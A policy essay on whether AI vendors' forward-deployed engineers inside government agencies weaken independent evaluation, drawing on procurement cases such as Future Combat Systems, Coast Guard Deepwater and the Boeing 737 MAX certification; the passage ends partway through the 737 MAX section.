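# Do vendor engineers embedded inside agencies weaken independent evaluation of AI systems?

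## What embedded vendor engineers do and what independent evaluation requires

An embedded vendor engineer is a supplier's employee who works inside the customer's organisation, building and adapting the supplier's product. The software industry calls them "forward-deployed engineers". Military and intelligence agencies were early hosts, and by 2026 the companies behind the leading AI models were advertising for such engineers to work in government. This matters for oversight because an agency that buys an AI system has to state what it wants, test what it gets and decide whether to accept it, and often the people on site who understand the system best work for the seller.

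Whether an embedded vendor engineer weakens the agency's judgement is an open question. The system may work only because of the engineer, and an agency can undermine its own testing without any vendor involvement.

### From Palantir to the AI laboratories

The title "forward deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services, health systems and businesses. *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*, by Fourth Age, a consultancy that partners with Palantir, dates the term to two decades ago, when Palantir was a start-up. But *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026) dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave the name to its solutions and integration engineers, a group that software firms tended to treat as low-status help. The military term was partly literal, since early employees worked at forward operating bases and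 on ships.

Palantir split its fieldwork between "Echoes", who find uses for the software, and "Deltas", who build it. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal describes this division for defence firms in *The Rise and Role of the Forward Deployed Engineer*. An Echo knows the customer's trade, picks a first problem that senior leaders care about, secures an executive sponsor and shapes the demonstration that will "create desire and buy-in". A Delta quickly writes a rough first version on site, in front of users. Engineers at headquarters then study what the Deltas built and turn the reusable part into a product feature for later customers, so the system tailored to one customer also serves as product research for the supplier.

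OpenAI (2026) described a typical engagement in May, when it launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company. The engagement begins with a diagnostic of where AI could create the most value. The customer's leaders and operating teams then help to select a few priority workflows, and embedded engineers "design, build, test, and deploy production systems" that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Palantir's contracts tend to start smaller, with a short bootcamp and a few licences, according to Andrusko (2026) in *The Palantirization of everything*. Palantir sometimes pays for its own engineers' time to win the customer, and more uses are added once the first has proved useful.

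The practice of embedding engineers spread fast. The Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, and a second acquisition brought its staff into the hundreds by July, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI launches AI deployment arm with more than $4B backing* reports that Anthropic formed a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs the same May. In October, Anthropic committed $100 million to train 10,000 "Frontier Deployed Engineers" by the end of 2027, according to *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026). Fore's *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that postings for forward-deployed engineers in the first eight months of 2026 were up more than 1,000% on a year earlier, against 13% for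 technology jobs generally. Microsoft, Meta and Google were hiring too. Some of this growth is relabelling, since cloud architects and solution engineers have done much the same work for years, as the market research firm TBR points out in *Forward-deployed Engineers*.

None of these figures separates government customers from commercial ones, but vendors do recruit for government posts. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* is an advertisement for people to embed with defence, intelligence and other federal customers, and Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Federal Civilian* covers civilian agencies and occasionally state and local ones. An embedded engineer may also work for an intermediary instead of the model's developer. Deloitte's government practice, for example, recruits staff to install Anthropic's models through its advertisement *Anthropic Forward Deployed Engineer*.

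The job is close to sales. Anthropic lists the general version of the post under sales in *Forward Deployed Engineer*. Alvarez & Marsal count growth in contract size among the three core measures of success, and TBR expects vendors to subsidise embedded engineers in return for larger renewals, faster growth in usage and "stronger account control". The employer therefore has a stake in most of the decisions the engineer can influence, though a heading on a careers page is weak evidence of how engineers behave day to day.

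### A purchase from need to monitoring

Suppose a benefits agency wants AI to summarise medical files for the officials who decide disability claims. In an orderly purchase, the managers of the claims service first establish that files take too long to read and that the delay is worth paying to fix. A vendor's engineer who is already in the building on another project can influence this step unnoticed by suggesting uses for AI. In its advertisement, Anthropic asks its federal engineers to "proactively identify new opportunities for AI deployment". The suggestions may be excellent, but an agency that learns of its needs from an AI company is less likely to ask whether a shorter form or ten more clerks would solve the problem.

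The next step is to write the requirements, which state what the buyer needs the system to do and how well. The claims agency, for example, might require that summaries omit a diagnosis in no more than one file in 200. Officials, users and procurement staff normally write requirements, though in defence the military users' side does. The embedded engineer knows that the model reads typed notes well and handwriting badly, so she can help the agency write a requirement that the system can meet, or one that leaves handwriting out. The job OpenAI advertises for its government engineers includes scoping work and "making trade-offs between scope, speed, and quality", and *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* treats discovering requirements as half the job and delivery as the other half. TBR adds that the engineers often help customers discover the use while building it. The requirement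 and the product then develop together, and the finished requirement can end up describing whatever the engineers managed to build.

Developmental testing is done while a system is being built, usually with the supplier, to find and fix faults. The supplier and the programme office (the agency's team that manages the purchase) decide what it covers. An embedded engineer belongs in this testing. She influences which cases the team tries and which failures it records, but this does little harm as long as nobody later presents the results as proof that the system works.

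That proof should come from operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions, under testers who answer to neither the supplier nor the programme office. Each US military service has its own test organisation, and a separate Pentagon office oversees testing of the largest programmes. Many civil agencies have no equivalent. An engineer on site could tune the system the week before the test, supply the logs testers use, or attribute a failure to user error. Even ordinary help could distort the results: if the claims officials get through their files because the engineer is there to answer questions, the test measures the software with her support, which the agency may not have later.

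Acceptance is the buyer's formal decision that a delivered system meets its requirements. A contracting officer, or an official acting for one, makes this decision. A security official separately grants an "authority to operate", the permission to run software on government networks. The embedded engineer has no formal say in either decision but may be the only technical adviser to the official who signs. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal recommends that embedded teams find a sponsor with authority to override gatekeeping when necessary, and that they obtain a written "authority to operate" carve-out when they arrive. This advice is for suppliers and doesn't show that any agency has agreed to such terms.

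After accepting a system, the agency monitors it, and inspectors or public auditors may review it from outside. This stage takes more work for AI than it did for older software because suppliers keep changing the underlying models. The vendor's embedded engineer often runs the monitoring dashboards. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, OpenAI says its own safety software will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, such as mass domestic surveillance, and that cleared OpenAI engineers on the government side provide "additional assurance". These checks are independent of the customer and may well restrain misuse, but they give the Pentagon no outside judgement of whether OpenAI's product is any good.

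In practice, agencies often take these steps out of order. When users already depend on a prototype, as with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, acceptance can be close to a formality.

### Four tests of independence

An evaluation is independent when the people judging a system don't gain from a good result, don't depend on anyone who does, and can choose the tests and report the findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes evaluators who use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds that evaluators must be able to repeat the tests and keep going over time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues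 that AI developers now largely control the evaluation process. That criticism can be turned into four tests for any evaluator an agency relies on.

One test of an evaluator's independence is who pays her. A tester on the agency's payroll passes, while an engineer paid by the vendor fails, however honest she is. A consultancy is harder to classify if the agency pays it to evaluate a model that it also earns fees from installing elsewhere. For such cases, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limiting the other services an auditor may sell and disclosing financial ties.

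An agency can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics to use, how to score) from authority over content (supplying tasks or data within someone else's framework). In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. A benefits agency that supplies a hundred sample claims but lets the vendor's engineer choose the metric and the pass mark is in a weaker position than the Kenyan researchers were.

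Control of data and access is probably the test that agencies most easily fail unintentionally. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that teams who designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, data or model access behind it never got beyond partial independence. The sample is small and the setting is very different from procurement. Kalkar and colleagues recount a closer case from earlier research. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on developers at its supplier, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about an algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency could not provide it credibly, completely or on time, and later audits suffered. This happened because the agency depended on the supplier for data, and it would have happened whether the developers sat in the agency's offices or in their own.

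The final test of independence is whether the evaluator may publish the findings. If an evaluator cannot release a bad result, the only people who learn of it are those with a reason to bury it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator keep editorial control and that the developer have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with a note where a redaction affects the conclusions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation disclose its contract terms and non-disclosure agreements. The public will not see reports on classified work, so a weaker test has to apply there, which is whether the findings reach someone outside the programme who can act on them.

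The list deliberately omits physical distance, because working closely with a developer can help an evaluator find problems. Charnock and colleagues write about embedding in the other direction, with independent evaluators working inside AI companies. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and this close access helped reveal several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kalkar and colleagues are warier, and see the enthusiasm for embedded assessors as the beginning of an evaluation field that works on developers' terms. Both groups agree that access is much less valuable without the freedom to choose methods and publish.

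### Conflicts of interest and capture

An organisational conflict of interest exists when a contractor's other interests could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. US procurement practice recognises three kinds:

- Unequal access to information: a contractor learns things through one contract that help it to win another. An embedded engineer sees the test scores of a rival's model, and her employer then bids against that rival.
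- Biased ground rules: a contractor helps to write the terms of a competition that it will enter. An engineer drafts a requirement for a document length that only her employer's model can handle.
- Impaired objectivity: a contractor judges its own work or its own products. An engineer measures the error rate of her employer's model, and the figure decides whether the agency renews the licence.

All three describe the contractor, while capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It can happen without anyone breaching a contract or acting dishonestly. One route is dependence, since an evaluator who needs the supplier's goodwill for future access has a reason to be lenient. The other is familiarity. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found much "cultural or social entanglement" between AI evaluators and the staff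 of the companies they assess, to the point that they shared assumptions about which risks matter. An official who has spent a year fixing a system alongside a likeable engineer is exposed to both pressures, and a conflict-of-interest form that the engineer's employer filled in correctly will not reveal them.

### The case for embedding, and the case against

Much of what an AI system has to cope with is not written down. Claims officials may know, for example, that one field in an old database is always wrong and skip it, but a remote developer would not find this in the specification or guess it. Fourth Age argues that the hardest problems can only be understood from inside the customer's organisation, among its data and habits. Andrusko, an investor who doubts that most companies can copy Palantir, still agrees that many AI projects stall before real use because the data is messy, integration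 is difficult and nobody is in charge.

An embedded engineer can also fix problems quickly. If she sees a summary go wrong in the morning, she may have a fix running by the evening, whereas the ordinary route would require a change request and a contract amendment. Agencies write specifications for technology they have never used, and an engineer who tells them early that the model can't meet a requirement may save them years. Embedding arguably even improves evaluation, because it exposes a system to real users and awkward data long before a formal test would. TBR says that once a vendor has put its own people inside a customer's organization, it can no longer pass the project off as a generic software installation, and customers expect it to answer for results.

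Nearly everyone who makes this case sells embedded engineering, invests in it or advises those who do. Their arguments are still reasonably sound, but each advantage makes the system harder to evaluate later. The agency's own staff may not learn what the engineer learns on site, in which case a tester has to ask the supplier. When an engineer fixes a fault the same day, the version tested last week no longer exists, and if nobody logged the fault, the failure rate looks lower than it was. An engineer's sense of what is realistic is limited to what her own company's product can do. Over time the agency may become locked in, unable to leave the supplier without large cost or loss of function. Andrusko lists high switching costs among the attractions of Palantir's early markets, and says the company often pushes customers into new ways of working, which it then builds into its software.

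Much of the disagreement depends on what else the agency has. An agency with its own testers, its own copy of the data and an official who can refuse to accept the system can use the vendor engineer's help and still check her work. If she was brought in because the agency had none of these, it may feel less need to hire anyone who could check her work once she fills the gap.

### What evidence would answer the question

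No study seems to have directly measured how embedded engineers affect evaluation, though research on the role is new and scattered, and the procurement literature may contain one. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* has the most relevant material. It reconstructs one completed engagement from the requirement discussions, the experiment log and the model the engineer delivered, but it does so to test whether AI agents could do the engineer's job.

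A proper study would need records of that kind from many agencies. It would compare agencies that bought similar systems with and without embedded engineers, looking at whether requirements loosened after the engineers arrived, how many tests came from outside the supplier, how far the supplier's error rates differed from independent ones, and what failed after acceptance. The comparison would have to account for selection, because agencies that host embedded engineers probably have harder problems and fewer technical staff to begin with. Their purchases would therefore go wrong more often even if the engineers did no harm. An agency that placed engineers in some regional offices a year before others would offer a cleaner test, because the same rules and management would apply to both groups.

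Case histories can show embedded vendor engineers weakening independent evaluation, but not how often this happens. A case supports the worry if documents show that these engineers changed a requirement, a test or an acceptance decision in a way that an independent evaluator would have resisted. It counts against the worry if independent testers reported serious faults while the engineers were on site and the agency acted on the report. Agencies that accepted bad systems without embedded engineers provide a baseline for how often purchases go wrong anyway. Without that baseline, a failure with engineers present is weak evidence that they caused it.

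## Contractors that ran their own programmes: Future Combat Systems and Deepwater

In the early 2000s the US Army and the US Coast Guard each hired a lead systems integrator, a company that runs a whole acquisition programme, including work the government would normally do itself. The integrators helped to settle requirements, supervised other suppliers and took part in judging the results, so they did much more of the buyer's job than an embedded vendor engineer usually does. If a supplier inside the buyer's organisation weakens independent evaluation, the damage ought to be visible in these programmes. Neither was an AI purchase, but both went wrong publicly enough that auditors, inspectors and congressional committees documented them in detail.

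### Why the Army hired Boeing

Future Combat Systems was the Army's attempt to replace most of its combat equipment with 14 new manned and unmanned systems, connected by an information network that did not yet exist. In May 2003 the Army made Boeing the lead systems integrator, and Boeing hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to share the job. The most detailed account is *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

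The Army wanted all of Future Combat Systems in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes, and its leaders didn't think their own workforce could manage that. The design called for an estimated 63 million lines of software, more than three times as much as the Joint Strike Fighter, while the Army's expertise was in equipment such as tanks. Its infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches were used to developing weapons separately, and the Army had struggled to make those weapons work together. It would also have struggled to staff a separate office for each new vehicle, because the Pentagon's civilian workforce had shrunk by an estimated 38% between 1989 and 2002, with much of the loss in acquisition.

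Army leaders also believed that contractors made most of their profit in production and therefore cared less about development. They thought an integrator would have a reason to get the design right if it earned well from development and the Army did not have to keep it for production. The Army wanted more say over suppliers further down the chain, and it kept a veto over the companies Boeing chose to build the main vehicles and systems. GAO said the Army had been thoughtful about the arrangement and candid about the limits of its own staff.

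### Shared requirements and shared tests

The Army set the operational requirements, meaning what a brigade with the new equipment should be able to do. Boeing and the Army then jointly worked out the requirements for the overall system and for each vehicle in it. On an ordinary programme, the Army would have set the vehicle requirements itself.

The vehicles' weight shows how this worked. The Army originally wanted its manned vehicles to weigh no more than 24 tons, so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them, but a 24-ton vehicle couldn't hold enough armour to survive. After working with Boeing on the problem, the Army allowed up to 29 tons and accepted that it would need the larger C-17. Part of the reason was that a lightweight armour the Army was developing outside Boeing's contract had performed worse than expected, so the change can't be put down to Boeing's influence alone.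 An independent evaluator would probably have agreed about the weight, but might also have asked whether the vehicle was still worth buying once it no longer fitted the aircraft it was designed for. The joint teams had less reason to ask that.

Boeing also led developmental testing. An organisation run jointly by Boeing and the Army managed the prototype tests. Boeing's contract paid for the prototypes, and Boeing recommended how many to build and of what type. For operational testing to succeed, the Army's own test command relied on Boeing to plan and carry out enough developmental testing first, and to correct the faults it found. According to GAO, some Army testers worried about whether they could do enough independent testing while working so closely with Boeing. The testers still worked for the Army, but they now depended on Boeing for part of their access to the system.

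Boeing was also a supplier to the programme it managed. The unit acting as integrator wrote the operating software that every other system had to connect to, and a separate Boeing unit won a competition, run by Boeing as integrator, to build the soldiers' display software. The original contract, an "other transaction agreement" exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, permitted this with safeguards. Congress objected to using such an agreement for so large and risky a programme. The conventional contract that replaced it in 2006 barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more subcontracts, though Boeing kept the software work it already had.

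The Army had few people to check any of this. On the joint team developing the network, an official on the integrator's side counted 28 integrator staff for every Army representative. The ratio was about 15 to one on the ground-vehicle team, where the Army knew more. Both figures overstate the Army's share, because its side of the count included support contractors.

### Fees for effort

The 2006 contract was worth $17.5 billion, including a fee of up to $2.3 billion for Boeing. About half of the fee was fixed and paid annually, and Boeing could earn the rest by meeting criteria attached to nine programme events. Under the fee schedule in GAO's report, roughly $1.9 billion would be available by the end of the critical design review in 2011, before the main demonstrations of whether the equipment worked. That timing mattered because problems in weapons programmes tend to emerge late. In 26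 earlier programmes, development costs had grown by about 28%, with most of the growth coming after the critical design review.

The criteria mostly rewarded activity. For one event worth about $100 million, Boeing had to update an analysis of how effective the force would be, but the criteria set no result that the analysis had to show. Boeing received the full amount. Army officials defended the approach by saying that earlier programmes had spent too little on planning and process at the start.

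Joint decisions also made it hard to say who was at fault. When the Army restructured the programme in 2004, it added requirements, and the cost and schedule grew. The Army took responsibility for the growth, measured Boeing against the new figures and paid the full incentive fee at the next event. This may have been fair to Boeing, but people outside the partnership could no longer learn much from the fee about how the original plan was going.

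### The 2007 warning and the 2009 cancellation

GAO's main warning in 2007 was that an agency that shares decisions with its contractor becomes "increasingly vested in the results" and less able to oversee them, especially when it has fewer skilled people. This problem resembles capture. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, had noticed the same tension in 2004 among Army staff who were both Boeing's teammates and the customer's representatives.

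The Pentagon's leadership was supposed to judge the programme more independently than the Army could. In 2003 it approved the start of development even though all 49 critical technologies were immature and its own policy called for mature ones. It promised to hold a fuller review 18 months later but never did. Its cost analysts then produced an independent estimate 24% to 43% above the Army's, but it let the Army keep using the lower figure. GAO attributes these decisions to government officials and doesn't describe Boeing's staff as taking part in them.

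Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, called the Army's strategy "experimental" in March 2007, according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007). His department nevertheless disputed part of the audit, saying that Boeing's role was typical for a prime contractor and that the auditors had confused the Army's operational requirements with the design specifications Boeing derived from them. GAO changed its wording from "defining" requirements to "refining" them, but still considered Boeing's role larger than usual.

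Congress had meanwhile ordered a formal decision in 2009 on whether to continue. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) described the programme as the centrepiece of the Army's plan for a lighter force, so the Army had strong reason to want it to continue. By then the estimated cost had roughly doubled, from $77 billion to at least $150 billion in 2003 dollars. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced that he would cancel the manned vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that June. Gates doubted that lightly armoured vehicles relying on better information suited the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the plan did not include the mine-resistant trucks the Pentagon had just bought. He also complained that the contract's fees gave the government too little leverage over cost. He was mostly criticising what the Army had asked for, and only the complaint about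 fees directly concerned the integrator's contract.

### Deepwater's patrol boats

Deepwater was a 25-year, $24 billion plan to replace or modernise the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2007) called it the largest and most complex acquisition in the service's history. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as the integrator. One of its early tasks was to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 feet to 123 feet for use until new ones arrived. Bollinger Shipyards, which had built them, did the work as a subcontractor.

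The Coast Guard had doubts about the hulls before it chose a contractor. In September 2000 it asked Bollinger whether a lengthened boat would be strong enough, and Bollinger answered with a calculation of the section modulus, a measure of how well a hull resists bending along its length. The government later sued, and Davis (2014) summarizes its account in the appeals court opinion *United States of America v. Bollinger Shipyards, Incorporated*. According to the complaint, Bollinger reported a section modulus of 7,152 cubic inches against a required minimum of 3,113, but had based the calculation on thicker hull plating than the boats had.

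A more specific warning came from the US Navy in August and September 2002. Scott Sampson worked for a Navy division that had designed a similar extension for a similar craft and thought the Coast Guard's design was likely to fail. He told Bollinger's head of engineering, as well as a technical director in the Deepwater office and Debu Ghosh, who ran the Coast Guard's boat engineering branch. Ghosh wanted to hire the Navy engineers for 14 days at the shipyard and a study of how the longer boat would behave at sea, for $42,000. The Deepwater office wouldn't pay, although the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later valued the conversion project at $90 million. Sampson and Ghosh described this to Congress in the committee's *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Contract* (2007).

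Ghosh's explanation was that the contract was "performance based", meaning that the Coast Guard specified the result it wanted and the contractor was solely responsible for the design. By that reasoning, the Coast Guard did not need to pay anyone to check the design, even though it would end up with the boats. Ghosh couldn't remember who had turned him down, but the refusal came from the government's own programme office, and nothing in his testimony suggests that the contractor's staff influenced it.

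Another outside check also never took place. In August 2002, an official at the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets shipbuilding standards, offered Bollinger a confidential review of the structure. The complaint quotes Bollinger's chief executive as worrying that the Coast Guard would require the review, "and the result is we BLOW the program". On the same day, Bollinger ran the strength calculation at least three times with different inputs, each set containing errors, and got 2,836, 3,037 and 5,232. It used 3,037 in an internal draft, sent the Coast Guard 5,232 and certified that the design complied. It then told the Coast Guard that the Bureau would check the figure, but the Bureau never did. The appeals court assumed these allegations were true when it decided that the lawsuit could proceed, and the parties settled without a trial.

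The integrator gave a different account. James Anton of Northrop Grumman told the House committee that the design had gone through two formal reviews, where about half of those present were Coast Guard personnel, and a production review. He said the Bureau had examined the hull extension and the new deckhouse, the Coast Guard had an office at the shipyard, and the Coast Guard's own inspection board had recommended accepting the boats. The two accounts are compatible. The Coast Guard took part in many reviews, but those reviews appear to have relied on Bollinger's own figure for the strength of the whole hull.

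The Coast Guard accepted the first converted boat, the *Matagorda*, in March 2004. That September its hull buckled in seas reported at four to six feet. Bollinger recalculated the section modulus and got 2,615, below the minimum. The Coast Guard had already accepted four boats when it learned of the error, and it accepted four more after the contractor proposed ways to strengthen them. The repairs didn't work, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats in November 2006 and formally revoked its acceptance the following May.

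The $42,000 review might not have produced a usable boat. Ghosh thought the Navy would have recommended strengthening the hull, but when the Coast Guard later did that, the boats still buckled and their propeller shafts still went out of alignment. He had since spent almost half a million dollars on outside experts without finding a definite cause. But the review would have had a good chance of exposing the wrong strength figure before the *Matagorda* entered the yard in February 2003. The Coast Guard could then have converted one boat and tested it at sea before committing to more, which Ghosh agreed would have been more prudent.

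Elijah Cummings, who chaired the House subcommittee on the Coast Guard, estimated that the conversions cost about $100 million. Professional Mariner's *Feds renew lawsuit against Bollinger in cutter cracked-hull case* reports that the government sought at least $78 million from the shipyard, Bollinger. The government settled for $8.5 million and Bollinger's agreement to drop its own contract claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*.

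### Who certified the electronics

The boats' electronics had separate faults, which the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department, investigated after a complaint from inside Lockheed Martin. The inspector general's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) found that 30 components on the patrol boats, and 12 on the small launches they carried, didn't meet the contract's standards for weather and sea conditions, although the contractor had certified that they did. On one form, the contractor wrongly stated that no weather requirement applied and called the certification "not really beneficial". The Coast Guard said it learned of the problem only in July 2005, after accepting seven boats, but the inspector general concluded that reading the form would have revealed it.

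Leo Mackay, who ran the joint venture, told the House committee that both sides had at first understood the weather standard to cover only the hull and machinery, and had extended it to the electronics in 2005. The inspector general had already rejected a similar defence, saying that the contract was clear and that a confused contractor should have asked for clarification.

The complaint came from Michael DeKort, a lead systems engineer at Lockheed Martin. He testified that the company had bought radios that weren't weatherproof for the open launches, and that his managers wouldn't replace them. It rained on the day the Coast Guard tested the first launch, and several radios shorted out. Joe Michel, the Coast Guard's lead electronics engineer on the joint team, said he had shared many of DeKort's concerns and had taken them as high as he could within the programme. The inspector general upheld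 two of DeKort's four complaints and found that the other two concerned equipment that met the contract's minimum terms. In this case, the company's and the Coast Guard's engineers worked closely together and both saw the faults, but their managers failed to act.

One part of the electronics faced an independent check. The boats handled classified messages, so they had to pass tests for stray signals that an eavesdropper could pick up. A Coast Guard official outside the Deepwater office could withhold permission to use the classified systems until he was satisfied. Michel testified that the *Matagorda* failed its first inspections, and Chad Jacoby, a later manager of the conversion project, described months of weekly meetings before the official approved each system. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that tests found no compromising signals from the cabling that DeKort had complained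 about. For the weather standard, the Coast Guard had relied on self-certification, with the same contractor and the same boats. The comparison suggests that an evaluator with the power to refuse approval can work inside an integrator's programme, but it is only one comparison, and the Coast Guard had already accepted the *Matagorda* before the issue was settled.

The Coast Guard had very few people to do such checking elsewhere. Cathy Martindale, a contracting officer for the *Matagorda* conversion, was responsible for three other Deepwater projects at the same time. She relied on a technical representative to tell her whether a product complied. When asked what the job needed, she suggested five contracting officers, each with two or three specialists.

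### Congress's limits and the Coast Guard's return

In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced it would take over the integrator's role. The House oversight committee's summary, *Coast Guard Adopts Reforms after Committee Hearing on Deepwater Contract* (2007), named the decision to hand design and production to the joint venture as a key cause of the defective ships. The Coast Guard also promised to put more of its own staff at the shipyards, make its engineering chief the technical authority for Deepwater, rely less on self-certification and have third parties evaluate new designs. John Mica, the senior Republican on the transportation committee, doubted that the Coast Guard could recruit and keep the staff it would need. Skinner (2007), the department's inspector general, was more hopeful and told Congress that the changes should improve results if the Coast Guard fully carried them out.

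Congress had already begun to restrict integrators. The defence authorisation act for 2007 barred the lead systems integrator on a major defence system from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any part of it. The ban doesn't apply if the defence secretary certifies that the company won the work in a competition with safeguards against conflicts of interest, or if a subcontractor chose the company through a process the company didn't control. The act for 2008 barred the Pentagon from hiring any new company as lead systems integrator on a major system from October 2010. In 2010 Congress stopped the Coast Guard from using private integrators, with limited exceptions.

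These laws deal with a company that manages a programme and also profits from its parts, as Boeing did with its software. They don't restrict embedded vendor engineers, even those who have considerable informal influence over requirements and tests.

### How much the integrators explain

The two programmes failed in nearly opposite ways. *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (Government Executive, 2007) reports that David Walker, then head of GAO, told Congress that the Coast Guard had given its integrator too much discretion with too little oversight, whereas the Army risked becoming too invested in decisions it shared with Boeing. Closeness to the contractor therefore can't explain both failures, but both agencies had too few people who could check the contractor's work.

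Deepwater's wider record is also better than its record on patrol boats. In 2007 GAO found that the first ship or aircraft was on or ahead of schedule in seven of ten classes. This is evidence that using an integrator doesn't always lead to failure, but being on schedule is weak evidence of quality. The deliveries that GAO listed as on time included the first eight small launches, on which the inspector general had found electronics that didn't meet the weather standard.

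Future Combat Systems would probably have struggled under any management. Its technologies were immature and its schedule was shorter than that of a single ordinary weapon. An Army office without Boeing would have faced the same problems with fewer software engineers. GAO thought the arrangement let the Army adjust more easily when priorities changed, and it also gave the Army more influence over suppliers than it normally had. GAO didn't consider integrators inherently flawed, but it advised treating any proposal to use one as a sign that the government might lack the capacity to manage what it was attempting.

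Some of the damage seems to have come from the arrangements themselves. Deepwater's contract let the integrator's team certify its own work and gave the programme office a reason to turn down the Navy's review. The Army shared decisions with Boeing on Future Combat Systems, which made it harder to hold the company to the original plan. The Army had wanted an integrator that it could drop before production, but by 2007 it was planning to give Boeing the first production contracts and had made the company responsible for planning future upgrades. GAO warned that this could make Boeing indispensable.

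## Evaluators employed by, paid by or close to the firm they judge

The Coast Guard let Deepwater's contractor certify its own electronics and had almost nobody to check the forms. Civil aviation has used a regulated version of that arrangement for decades, and economists have measured what happens when inspectors are paid by the companies they inspect or work near them for years. An embedded vendor engineer has all of these ties. The vendor pays her salary, its income depends on the agency's evaluation, and she works every day beside the officials who will make it. The findings apply to her only in part, though, because the people studied were formally evaluators and she isn't.

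### Why aircraft makers certify their own work

A new airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of its design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees make these findings on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, called authorised representatives, while it was developing the 737 MAX. They were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

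The most detailed account of how this worked is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, but it used to appoint the engineers itself, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A programme created in 2005 let experienced manufacturers appoint and manage their own representatives. Boeing's managers and advisers then stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. This is one person's recollection, but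 it reflects a real difference between the systems. Boeing paid its engineers under both, but the FAA appointed them directly only under the old one.

The case for delegation is mostly practical. The FAA has too few people to examine every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any inspector could. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reasons. The FAA planned to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep whatever was novel or critical to safety. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but that record would be hard to explain if delegation routinely let dangerous designs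 through.

The FAA delegated far more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing than it had first intended. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for five families of aircraft. Of these staff, 24 were engineers, and only six of the engineers were senior. Technical reviewers commissioned by the FAA after the crashes doubted that this was enough.

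The FAA had also already found, through enforcement investigations, that some Boeing employees who were meant to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company.

### How MCAS escaped a full review

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and chose to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update needed larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher on the wings. As a result, the nose tended to pitch up further at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then added software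 called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. The same kind of false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

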